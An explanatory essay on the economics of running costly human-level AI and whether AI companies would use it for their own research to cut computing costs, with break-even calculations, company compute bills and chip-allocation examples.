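# Whether expensive human-level AI would make itself cheaper by doing AI research

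## What would it mean for the first human-level AI to be too expensive to use widely?

Human-level AI is a system that can do the work of a skilled professional in most jobs done on a computer, whatever it costs to run. An hour of its work might cost more than an hour of the person it could replace, in which case most firms would keep employing the person. One argument is that this would not last long. AI companies would put a few expensive copies to work on AI research, the research would make AI cheaper to run, and the cheaper copies would do more of the same research. Judging that argument first requires knowing where the cost of running AI comes from.

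### Training costs and running costs

A company that makes an AI model pays for computing power at two stages, training and inference. In training, it adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model, first until the model predicts text well and later until it solves practice problems. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, and inference cost is the cost of running a model on a task. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes a new round of arithmetic, so an answer ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much computing.

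The company pays for training once, however many people use the model. If the number of tasks grows tenfold, the training cost per task falls to a tenth. The inference cost per task does not fall in this way, because each new task needs its own computation.

Within limits, a developer can get the same output by using more computation for training and less for inference, or the reverse. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, gives a hypothetical case in *Train once, deploy many*. A model takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and its owner uses another 10²⁶ to run it. If the owner doubles the computation for inference, twice as many copies run and output doubles. If the owner puts the extra 10²⁶ into training instead, the better model produces the same doubled output with the original amount of inference. This trade often works over a few factors of ten, beyond which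 returns diminish in either direction.

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) explored several techniques for making this trade. One is to have the model reason step by step before it answers, which uses more tokens but tends to give better answers. Another is to let the model try many times and keep the best attempt. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives an example in a review of ways to score AI systems against their cost. The programming system AlphaCode solved almost no problems at the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million, so roughly doubling the score took a thousand times as many tries. Without a way to recognise right answers that takes little compute, the common ways of choosing among attempts stop helping after several hundred.

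MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* has a worked case from GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. To reach a score of 70%, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens where the larger model needed about 111,000, so some fourteen times as many. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI.)

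Recent AI models have become better at using large budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), working with the security firm Irregular, found that in cybersecurity tests, recent models make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow, and solve previously unsolved problems. A company that wants the best performance therefore has a reason to spend heavily on each task.

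### The expectation of cheap copies, and Ord's argument against it

An older view held that running a copy of the first human-level AI would cost far less than a worker's wage from the first day. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, and the same chips can run the model once training ends. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that they could run "millions" of copies at once. Holden Karnofsky argued in his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that whoever built the first human-level system could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. On this view, the owner would rent out the copies at a profit, spend the profit on chips to run more copies, and repeat the cycle.

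In February 2025, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, compared two ways of improving AI in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought. One was to scale up pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The other was to spend more on inference, which means running the trained model. At the time, unnamed employees of the leading companies were reporting only modest gains from larger pre-training, and spending more on inference looked like the new way forward. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training (0.7 of a factor of ten). A hundredfold increase in inference would then match a roughly 25-fold increase in pre-training, without the company having to train a larger model.

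That improvement adds to the cost of every use, and each further tenfold increase in inference can raise that cost by up to ten times. It also reduces the number of copies that a given stock of chips can run. After a hundredfold increase, a new model can do only 1% as many tasks on its first day as it could have if the same ability had come from pre-training. Ord concluded that there might be an initial period in which human-level systems exist but cost more than the equivalent human labour. He also acknowledged that "human-level" is a vague term when AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and suggested asking, for each job, whether the first system to do it better than a person costs more or less than that person's wage.

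The price of OpenAI's o3 had already led to much the same conclusion in January 2025. At its most expensive setting, o3 cost around $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average online worker scores about 75%. If the first human-level systems cost a similar amount per task, their owner could not deploy hundreds of millions of copies, so it becomes much less plausible that they would suddenly outmanoeuvre humanity through sheer numbers.

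Ord thought researchers could use a period of high prices to study human-level AI systems for safety, and to demonstrate them to world leaders, before the systems had transformed society. A thief who stole such a model would still have to pay to run it. Access would also become unequal, because customers with more money could buy better answers. OpenAI was by then charging ten times as much for the version of its service that used the most inference.

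The whole argument depends on whether a company uses the extra inference in deployment or in training, as Ord pointed out. If it uses the inference in training, it pays for it only once. His example was DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind let a model that judged positions at a glance search through moves and countermoves, which made it stronger but much more expensive to run. It then trained the next version to reach the same conclusions without the search, and repeated the cycle. Each round turned a running cost into a training cost. If companies can do the same for office work and research, they could soon train a cheap model to imitate an expensive first system. That may be harder because most professional work has no result as clear as a win in Go.

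### Comparing the bill with what a person would charge

AI can cost more per task without becoming more expensive relative to people, because the tasks may be getting larger. Ryan Greenblatt made this point in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published in February 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A model uses more tokens on a day-long job than on a ten-minute one, but a person would also charge more for the day. A fairer comparison uses the human-equivalent hour, which is as much AI work as a skilled person would do in one hour. The affordability gap is the cost of a human-equivalent hour divided by the hourly cost of the person who could do the work. A gap below one means the AI is cheaper.

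Greenblatt described how the length of task that can be completed grows with the budget. For a person, twice the money buys a task twice as long. An AI system follows a similar line on short tasks, but extra spending buys less and less as it nears the limit of its ability. Progress can come in two ways. A better model may stay on the line for longer, so its longest tasks cost more but the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same. Or the gain may come from spending more relative to the human price of the same task, which pushes that ratio towards one and eventually past it. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with likely exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He drew his curves from made-up data, though, so they cannot show which kind was more common.

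Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), had already attempted the measurement. He worked from a METR chart that plots spending against time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour. Dividing Ord's hourly figures by that wage gives these gaps:

| Model and kind of task | Cost of a human-equivalent hour | Affordability gap |
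|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 | 0.003 |
| Grok 4, where its gains level off | $13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 1.0 |
| o3, at its cheapest | $40 | 0.33 |
| o3, 90-minute tasks | $350 | 2.9 |

Ord saw moderate evidence here that even the hourly cost was rising exponentially as models took on longer tasks. He was wary of the OpenAI numbers because METR appeared to have estimated them from the prices of the older o1, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. Greenblatt, in the discussion under *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, added that METR's curves show how agents perform when cut off early, and that agents could probably do much better for the same money.

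The chart also inflates hourly costs because it applies the same budget ceiling to every task in the set. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the ceiling has to be high enough to cover those tasks. Ord's method then divides that ceiling by the shorter horizon. GPT-5 needed a ceiling of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, yet its median successful run on tasks of that length cost $1.29. A more direct estimate multiplies METR's public token counts by list prices. By this estimate, successful runs on tasks near a leading model's horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and that share has not trended upward from one leading model to the next.

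The 3% probably understates the models' relative cost, because they may succeed mainly on the cheap tasks and they fail half the time at the horizon. METR's review gives a formula that accounts for failures by dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. This would turn 3% into 6% if failed runs cost the same as successful ones. The formula assumes that telling failures from successes costs nothing. If a skilled person has to check the work, the checking could easily cost more than the AI.

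In July, METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) made the comparison on a task closer to real AI research, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the hours behind past entries. It estimated that a 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for tokens and chip time to improve on the March 2026 record, and looked for the budget at which the AI and a person would have achieved the same speedup. The AI achieves more than a person below that budget and less above it. The budget was zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which made no real progress, and between $600 and $3,300 for the other four models, with Opus 4.8 the highest.

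These figures are uncertain. If a 1% speedup costs $1,000 of human work, the crossing point for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the point rises to $14,400. Test runs on chips also made up 70 to 90% of most bills, so running the model was the smaller expense. METR attributed part of the chip expense to its own inefficient set-up, but doubted that a more efficient one would move the crossing points much. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, newer models that might do better.

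A slightly better AI can cost several times as much, even when the sums are small. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested AI agents on long AI-research tasks. Opus 4.7 had the best score, 0.790, at an average cost of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772, about 2% lower, for $16.50, less than a fifth of the cost. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $89.90 would pay a researcher for 36 minutes, but a score of 0.79 can't be converted into hours of human work.

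AI in 2026 is far cheaper than people on many of the tasks it can do, but its cost climbs steeply near the limit of its ability. If ordinary progress extends the range of tasks AI does cheaply to cover most professional work, there may never be much of a gap between building human-level AI and being able to afford to use it widely. The gap could be large if a company gets there early by spending fifty times the usual budget on a model that otherwise falls just short. AISI's *More compute, more capability* makes this expensive route look more realistic, since raising the spending limit on agents changed which tasks they could solve as well as their scores.

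### An invented example and four links

Suppose human-level AI at first costs $5,000 per hour of work, while a researcher at an AI company costs $500 and an office worker costs $50. These figures are invented, and the first is far above what AI work costs today. The affordability gap would be 10x for the researcher and 100x for the office worker. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, one copy of the AI would cost $10 million, compared with $1 million for the researcher and $100,000 for the office worker.

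That price would fall even if the system never did any research, because chips improve and human researchers find savings. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, which would close the hypothetical 100x gap in two to three years. An argument that AI would make itself cheaper therefore has to show that the price would fall faster than it would have anyway, and this takes four steps.

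1. **Costly copies pay off inside AI companies.** In the invented example the company pays ten times a researcher's rate, so it needs a reason to want the AI hour anyway, such as a shortage of researchers to hire.
2. **Companies use them there.** Internal use means running a model inside the company that built it, for that company's own work. The same chips could serve paying customers or run experiments, and the company has to give some of that up.
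3. **Their research cuts running cost.** The copies have to raise run-time efficiency, which is how much work of fixed quality a model does per unit of computing power when it runs. If they double it, the invented hour falls from $5,000 to $2,500.
4. **The saving speeds further cuts.** At $2,500 an hour the same budget buys twice as many hours of research. Diminishing returns work against this, since each further improvement takes more research effort than the last, and the second halving may need more than twice the hours of the first.

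If the first or second link failed, human-level AI would remain a demonstration until its price fell for other reasons. If only the fourth failed, the company would still halve the cost, narrowing the hypothetical gap for office work from 100x to 50x. Human researchers and better chips would have to close the rest.

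## When does an AI that costs more than a person pay off inside an AI company?

Once one worker finds an efficiency idea, an AI company can use it on every suitable chip it runs. Chips run the same few kernels over and over, both to train models and to process customers' requests. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. If an engineer rewrites a kernel to run faster, for example, the company can copy the new version to all its machines at almost no cost, and each machine then gets more work done. The rewrite takes the engineer the same amount of time whether the company has a hundred chips or a million.

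An idea that makes an AI company's computing more efficient is worth more the larger the company's computing bill, and its value doesn't depend on how many copies of the AI it took to find it. Most office work doesn't scale this way. An hour spent on one client's tax return helps only that client, so an AI that costs more than an accountant loses money on every return it prepares, and running more copies adds to the loss. The company that built the AI could therefore profit from using it even when an accounting firm would not.

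### The break-even rule

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let an expensive AI look for a way to cut its computing bill. The attempt takes *h* human-equivalent hours at a cost of *c* each, so the company pays *h × c* whether or not anything comes of it. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*. A success saves a share *s* of the yearly bill it applies to, *B*, and the saving lasts for *T* years, until something better supersedes it. A success is therefore worth *s × B × T*. A company that makes many such attempts can expect each to be worth *p* times that, so it should run the AI if:

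*p × s × B × T > h × c*

In the invented example, an hour of human-level AI costs $5,000. If a company's yearly bill is $10 billion, and an attempt to improve a kernel has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1% of it for half a year, a success saves $50 million. The attempt is therefore worth $5 million, which pays for 1,000 hours. If the bill is only $10 million, the same attempt is worth $5,000, which pays for one hour. Few people could improve a kernel in an hour, so a small company would do better to wait for others to publish their improvements.

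At the $10 billion company, the AI breaks even if 1,000 hours of its work save an average of 0.1%. That allows it 10,000 hours per 1% saved, or five years of one person's work. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun needed about 16 hours per 1%, but this comparison makes the AI's task look easier than it is. The speedrun's model trains in under two minutes, so contributors can test an idea almost at once, and the 16 hours leave out much of the thinking behind the ideas. One of the two contributors METR interviewed estimated that he spent about 500 hours over a year on background thinking and discussion. METR also estimated that an original change took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% as one adapted from existing work, and specialists at a large AI company have probably already made most of the easy changes to its code.

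The chance of success, *p*, should count only improvements that engineers would use. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the changes that two AI models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had made. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these made up only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected ideas worked only because the AI had tuned them closely to the contest's exact target. If a company could use only 60% of its AI's successes, *p* in the invented example would fall from 0.1 to 0.06, and the attempt would pay for 600 hours instead of 1,000.

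Half a year is a reasonable guess for *T* if the saving works on only one model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) gives about four months between the releases of GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.2. At Anthropic, models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic招股书里的秘密* (梁, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the company's share prospectus. A faster kernel can last longer, since the next model may use the same operation on the same chips. But *T* also ends when the company's engineers would have found the improvement without the AI. If they would have found it two months later, the attempt in the invented example would be worth $1.7 million, or about 330 hours.

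### Computing bills in 2025 and 2026

The hypothetical $10 billion bill is no longer large for a leading company. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A later filing put the total for the first nine months of 2026 at roughly $18.8 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic therefore spent almost $10 billion from July to September, more than in the previous six months. It also has $70.7 billion of payments due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

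OpenAI's accounts for 2025 give a rougher figure. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports a $7.5 billion cost of revenue, probably largely for running models for customers. OpenAI also paid Microsoft $10.59 billion out of its research budget. Together these come to about $18 billion. Some of that may have gone on things other than chips, but Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI books the computing for its free users as sales and marketing, which would make the true bill higher.

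The table applies the same hypothetical attempt to each of these bills. The attempt costs $5,000 an hour and has a one-in-ten chance of cutting the bill by 1% for half a year.

| Company and period | Yearly bill | Worth of one attempt | Hours it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company (invented) | $10 million | $5,000 | 1 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $7.3 billion | $3.7 million | 730 |
| Large company (invented) | $10 billion | $5 million | 1,000 |
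| OpenAI, 2025 | about $18 billion | $9 million | 1,800 |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026, at a yearly rate | about $39 billion | $20 million | 3,900 |
| Anthropic, payments due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $35 million | 7,100 |

If compute bills keep growing, the same idea will be worth several times more in 2027 than it was in 2025. OpenAI raised the compute spending target it gave investors from around $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

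These figures overstate the value of many ideas, because *B* is only the part of the bill that an idea applies to. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of Anthropic's contracts, which lists $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31 billion for Microsoft and up to $86 billion for two smaller firms that rent out Nvidia chips. Google and Amazon both design their own chips, and engineers have to rewrite a kernel for each design. A kernel for Google's chips would apply to at most a third of that computing.

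Anthropic also has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". A 1% saving would therefore free 1% of the chips for other work rather than take 1% off these payments, so it is worth as much as that work.

### Why not hire a person at $500?

A company can use the rule to check whether using the AI is better than doing nothing. In the invented example, a researcher does the same hour of work for $500, so the $5 million cost of the attempt would buy 10,000 hours of a researcher's time. If the company can get those hours, it should hire researchers instead.

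Companies today rarely have to decide whether to use an AI that costs more than a person because, as Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents*, AI is usually either cheaper than a person at a task or unable to do it. A sensible company therefore starts with the AI and turns to people once the AI stops making progress. If an AI could do everything a researcher can but cost ten times as much, the company would use its researchers first, and the AI would be worth running only for work they had no time to do.

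#### What researchers cost

The cost gap between AI and human researchers depends on what the humans cost, and $500 an hour may be too low for a leading company. METR's rate of $150 an hour matches a salary of $300,000 for a junior AI researcher. Sevilla and colleagues used OpenAI's visa filings, which listed salaries from $150,000 to $685,000, to estimate an average base salary of $310,000 there in 2025. They added around 40% for benefits. OpenAI also awarded its 3,500 staff $6 billion in shares that year, or about $1.7 million each. The total is a little over $2 million per person, or about $1,070 an hour.

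At that rate, the AI in the invented example would cost about five times as much as the average OpenAI employee. The average includes staff who do no research and depends heavily on share awards, which may become less generous.

Hiring someone can cost more than their pay, because a company that offers more to new hires may have to raise its existing staff's pay. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, and it wants 100 more. If a 5% raise for everyone attracts them, the extra 100 cost $205 million a year, or about $1,000 an hour each. If it takes a 43% raise, they cost about $1 billion a year, or $5,000 an hour each, and a human-level AI at that price would be just as good a buy.

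However, AI companies have found many people to hire. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026, according to 梁. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. They note that these counts don't separate researchers from other staff. People who can speed up a mature kernel may be much harder to find than the average recruit.

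#### The chips that researchers use

Human and AI researchers both also need chips for test runs, and this shared cost makes the AI less expensive relative to the person. OpenAI's $10.59 billion of research payments to Microsoft in 2025 come to about $3 million for each of 3,500 employees, or $1,500 per working hour. If every hour of research needed $1,500 of computing for tests, the person in the invented example would cost $2,000 an hour and the AI $6,500. The AI would then cost about three times as much as the person, instead of ten times.

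This calculation is rough. The payments include the computing for final training runs, which a company needs however many researchers it has, and the 3,500 employees include many who never run a test. The calculation also assumes that the company can buy more chips for tests whenever it adds workers. If it can't, each extra worker, human or AI, leaves fewer chips for the others.

#### Speed

An AI can work day and night, and a company can run several copies at once on different parts of a job. Speed matters because each week of delay shortens the half-year in which the saving counts. The next table takes a 500-hour job with the same one-in-ten chance of saving 1% of a $10 billion bill, and a person who works 40 hours a week. The attempt is worth $5 million if the work finishes at once and nothing if it takes 26 weeks.

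| Who does the job (invented) | Weeks taken | Worth by then | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 12.5 | $2.6 million | $0.25 million | $2.3 million |
| Five researchers | 2.5 | $4.5 million | $0.25 million | $4.3 million |
| One AI copy, day and night | 3 | $4.4 million | $2.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Ten AI copies, day and night | 0.3 | $4.9 million | $2.5 million | $2.4 million |

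Ten copies do slightly better than one researcher but much worse than five. Speed is therefore a good reason to pay for the AI only if the company doesn't have five suitable people free, or if people can't divide the job among themselves. If they can't divide it, the choice depends on the size of the bill. With a $39 billion bill, roughly Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, a single copy gains about $15 million and a single researcher $10 million, because each week of delay costs almost four times as much as in the table.

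The table assumes that neither people nor AI wait for results. In practice, waiting for tests would slow both down, the AI more so, because people can leave tests running on nights and weekends, when they wouldn't be working anyway. METR found that its agents could spend their budget for running the model about twice as fast once they could run tests side by side on more chips.

#### Work that nobody has time for

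Taking a researcher off other work costs the company whatever that work would have produced, which can be far more than the researcher's pay. Suppose a researcher earns $500 an hour, and the least useful hour in the research team's week is worth $6,000 to the company. Moving a researcher from that hour to kernel work costs $6,000, so an AI that does the same work for $5,000 is cheaper. The company would still rather hire someone new at $500, so this reason to use the AI, too, depends on a shortage of people.

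Outsiders can't easily tell how much a researcher's hour is worth. Anthropic earned $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026, or about $3,300 per working hour. That figure is an average over all staff, before the cost of computing, so it doesn't measure what one more researcher would add. It suggests that an extra hour of ordinary work at such a company is probably worth less than $5,000. For an expensive AI to pay off, the company would have to give it tasks with an unusually high return.

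A company with a large computing bill has many such tasks, including small ones. With the invented $10 billion bill, a one-in-ten chance of saving just 0.01% for half a year is worth $50,000, which pays for ten hours of AI work. A team might leave hundreds of jobs this size undone because each would distract from something bigger. Giving them to the AI would still take some of the team's time, because somebody has to check a change before it goes onto every machine. At these prices, an hour of checking for every ten hours of AI work adds only 1% to the cost of that work, but if researchers are already short of time, checking could limit how many of these jobs get done.

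### The chips' best other use

The hypothetical $5,000 covers only what the company pays for computing. An hour of AI work costs more than that if the company could have used the chips more profitably. For example, if customers are waiting for capacity, the company also gives up the revenue it would have earned from them.

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much that might be. According to press reports that Sevilla and colleagues collected, the company spent around $4.5 billion on computing to serve paying users in 2025 and had revenue of about $13.1 billion, or about $2.90 for each dollar of that computing. At that rate, the chips used for the invented $5,000 hour could have brought in about $14,500. An extra dollar of computing would probably earn less than this average, because the most valuable customers already have what they need.

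A shortage of chips need not change the break-even point, because it raises the value of the savings as well as the cost of running the AI. The hypothetical attempt frees $5 million of computing on average, which could bring in about $14.5 million from customers. Running the AI means giving up $14,500 of revenue per hour, so the attempt still breaks even at 1,000 hours. But if the company runs the AI while chips are scarce and the savings arrive after new data centres have opened, those 1,000 hours cost more than the savings are worth.

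The comparison with a person does change, because a researcher's pay stays at $500 an hour while the AI's true cost rises to $14,500, or 29 times as much. The $14.5 million would pay for 29,000 hours of researchers' time, up from 10,000. A company that is short of chips should therefore be keener to cut its computing, but it should also try harder to hire people to do that work.

### The first AI workforce

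Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on human-level AI at the invented price of $5,000 an hour. It gets 200,000 hours of work, or about 100 researcher-years, which adds 5% to a research staff of 2,000. About 23 copies running day and night would do this work. At this price, the older view that the first human-level AI would arrive as millions of copies would be off by a factor of tens of thousands or more. The same $1 billion would pay for 1,000 researchers at $500 an hour, if the company could find them.

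A company whose staff grows two- to threefold a year adds 5% to its headcount in roughly two to four weeks. So the first AI workforce would be worth about as much as a month's hiring, unless the copies were much better than the average researcher or did jobs the company couldn't fill.

Whether the $1 billion pays off again depends on the computing bill. It funds 200 attempts of 1,000 hours. On the invented odds, 20 of these succeed and save 1% each, or about 20% of the bill for half a year in total. With a $10 billion bill, the savings would only just cover the cost. With Anthropic's $70.7 billion of payments, the company would need savings of just under 3% to break even.

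Two hundred attempts are unlikely to have equal odds, because a company tries the most promising ideas first. It should stop when one more dollar spent on AI saves only one more dollar, even if earlier dollars saved far more. Cunningham derives that, at the best budget, spending divided by the value of the savings equals the elasticity of that value with respect to spending, which is the percentage it rises when spending rises by 1% and other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more spending on AI adds 0.25% to the value of the savings, the company should stop when the savings are worth four times the budget. AI could therefore be very useful to a company that spends little on it.

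Similar reasoning gives an idea of how much $1 billion would add to research. Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as the product of three inputs: researchers' time, computing for test runs and computing for AI researchers. If a company divides its money well, another dollar buys the same amount of research whichever input it goes to, and each input's elasticity equals its share of the cost. The share a company spends on AI researchers would show how much they matter to its research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this.

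OpenAI's research budget was $19.18 billion in 2025, so $1 billion would be about 5% of it. With an elasticity of 0.05, 10% more AI hours would raise research effort by about 0.5%. If that elasticity held, halving the cost of the hypothetical AI hour would double the hours that $1 billion buys but raise research effort by less than 4%.

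## Would AI companies use a costly system mainly on their own research?

Even if a costly AI would pay for itself inside the company that built it, the company might have a better use for the chips. It can divide them among running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) as researchers, running experiments to test research ideas, and running models for paying customers.

### Dividing the chips

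A company has divided its chips well when the last dollar of computing earns the same in every use. If it earned more in one use, the company could gain by moving chips there. Each extra dollar spent on a use earns less than the one before, because the company tries the most promising ideas and serves the best-paying customers first.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, and doubling the spending on any job halves the return on the last dollar spent on it. The figures in this table are invented.

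| Job | Spending at first | Last dollar earns | Spending after moving chips | Last dollar earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | $6.0 billion | $2.00 | $5.7 billion | $2.10 |
| Experiments | $3.0 billion | $2.00 | $2.9 billion | $2.10 |
| AI agents | $1.0 billion | $3.00 | $1.4 billion | $2.10 |

At first, the last dollar spent on agents earns 50% more than the last dollar spent on other uses, but agents end up with only 14% of the computing. At the hypothetical price of $5,000 an hour, that share pays for about 280,000 hours of human-level AI, or 140 researcher-years. For agents to get half of the computing, the last dollar spent on them would have to earn $18 at first.

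The returns from adding more agents probably fall quickly, because agents need chips to test their ideas and people to check their work. In a July 2026 note, METR guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of AI research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that human review of code had become a bottleneck, and that staff working with its models produced far more ideas than the company could pursue.

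A company can also rent more chips. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If it could rent freely, it should expand all three jobs until the last dollar spent on each brought in just one dollar. But chips are scarce. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that demand for models was growing faster than capacity.

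A company could still reserve the costly system for research, running a few copies internally while customers continued to use cheaper models. Most of the company's chips would then be used for things other than research.

### How OpenAI divided its chips in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on running models for users, so R&D took nearly three-quarters of the total. The estimate is based on figures that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year, and on an assumption about how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years.

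The $5 billion covers final training runs as well as experiments. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, GPT-4.5's final run cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. The higher figure assumes 100,000 chips running for 165 days at $3 per chip-hour. Most of the money therefore went to experiments, other models and runs that led to no release.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between R&D and users in 2025. Epoch also estimates that the company's computing power quadrupled that year. If OpenAI's chips were divided in roughly the same proportions as its spending, computing for users grew seven- or eightfold while computing for R&D grew less than threefold.

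Customers had become more profitable over the same period. OpenAI tracks a "compute margin", which Fortune (2025) describes as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. It rose from 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025, according to *OpenAI Achieves 70% Compute Margin Breakthrough Amid Enterprise Expansion Drive* (2025), citing The Information. At those margins, a dollar of computing for paying users brought in $1.54, then $2.08, then $3.33. These are averages, so the last dollar spent probably brought in less, but OpenAI moved its chips in the direction the rule predicts.

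### Reasons to keep the system inside

An AI company may gain more from an hour of AI work than any customer would pay for it, because the company can apply one good idea to all its chips. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model in July 2026, with rewriting kernels, which helped cut the cost of serving users by 20%. OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on computing for paying users in 2025, so a 20% cut would save about $900 million a year, enough to buy 180,000 hours of AI work at the hypothetical price of $5,000 an hour. OpenAI did not estimate how much its engineers would have saved without the model.

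Selling the system would also help rivals, who could use it for their own research or train cheaper models to imitate its answers (distillation). How much a company gains by not selling depends on its lead. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts its model Sol within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5 on a broad index of ability. When two companies are this close, one that refuses to sell loses customers to the other, whose researchers have a comparable model anyway. A company a year ahead would gain more by not selling.

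Secrecy is a weaker reason to use a system mainly for internal research. A company can sell a model and still hide its faster kernels, since customers see only prices and speed. OpenAI described its savings in general terms 20 days after GPT-5.6's full release, and two of the programming languages it uses to write kernels are open source. It presumably valued the publicity more than hiding the outline of its methods.

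Until a company releases a model, it is the model's only user, whether or not it has decided to favour research. The table compares the earliest signs of internal use of three leading models with their release dates.

| Model | Sign of internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic polled its research staff about it in March 2026 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's staff tested it before a limited preview | 9 July 2026 |
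| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI was running training experiments by 20 July 2026 | By early September 2026 |

The gaps seem to be weeks or a few months, though neither company gives the day staff first had each model. During internal testing of GPT-5.6, the average active researcher at OpenAI produced more than twice as many tokens a day as at the peak for GPT-5.5. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that researchers' spending on agents jumped in late July and guessed that this was when they got Astra.

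If the delay lasted six weeks, a company spending $1 billion a year on human-level AI at the invented price would get about 23,000 hours of exclusive use, roughly a year's work for a dozen researchers. That would be a useful head start, but too little to change the company's costs much unless the AI found something unusually good.

The dangers that delay a release can also limit use inside the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led the company to confine it to more secure research systems. In the following week, the computing that researchers used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the Astra-class share of this computing fell from about a quarter to about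 a tenth. OpenAI's researchers had other work for the chips within days, so additional computing for their next-best experiments must have had some value too.

### Reasons to sell it

A company needs revenue, but investors can fund it while it waits. OpenAI spent more on R&D computing in 2024 than it earned in revenue, which was around $3.7 billion. Investors fund such research because they expect larger sales later, and a company that sold little for years would find it harder to persuade them. The incentive to serve customers has probably grown since then. Leading AI companies' revenue rose faster in 2026 than in 2025, and one explanation Epoch AI considers is that coding agents became good enough to sell widely around the end of 2025.

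#### Buyers who would pay thousands of dollars an hour

Some outside customers could also apply one good result to a very large sum of money. If the company sold our hypothetical hour, which costs it $5,000, at a 70% margin, the customer would pay about $16,700. The next table lists four hypothetical buyers and how many hours a single success would pay for.

| Buyer (invented) | What a success is worth | Hours at $5,000 | Hours at $16,700 |
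|---|---|---|---|
| Fund with $100 billion that earns an extra 0.01% in a year | $10 million | 2,000 | 600 |
| Drug company that starts earning $1 billion a year one week sooner | $19 million | 3,800 | 1,150 |
| Chip designer that finds a flaw before a $20 million production run | $20 million | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Bank that cuts the chance of a $500 million break-in by one percentage point | $5 million | 1,000 | 300 |

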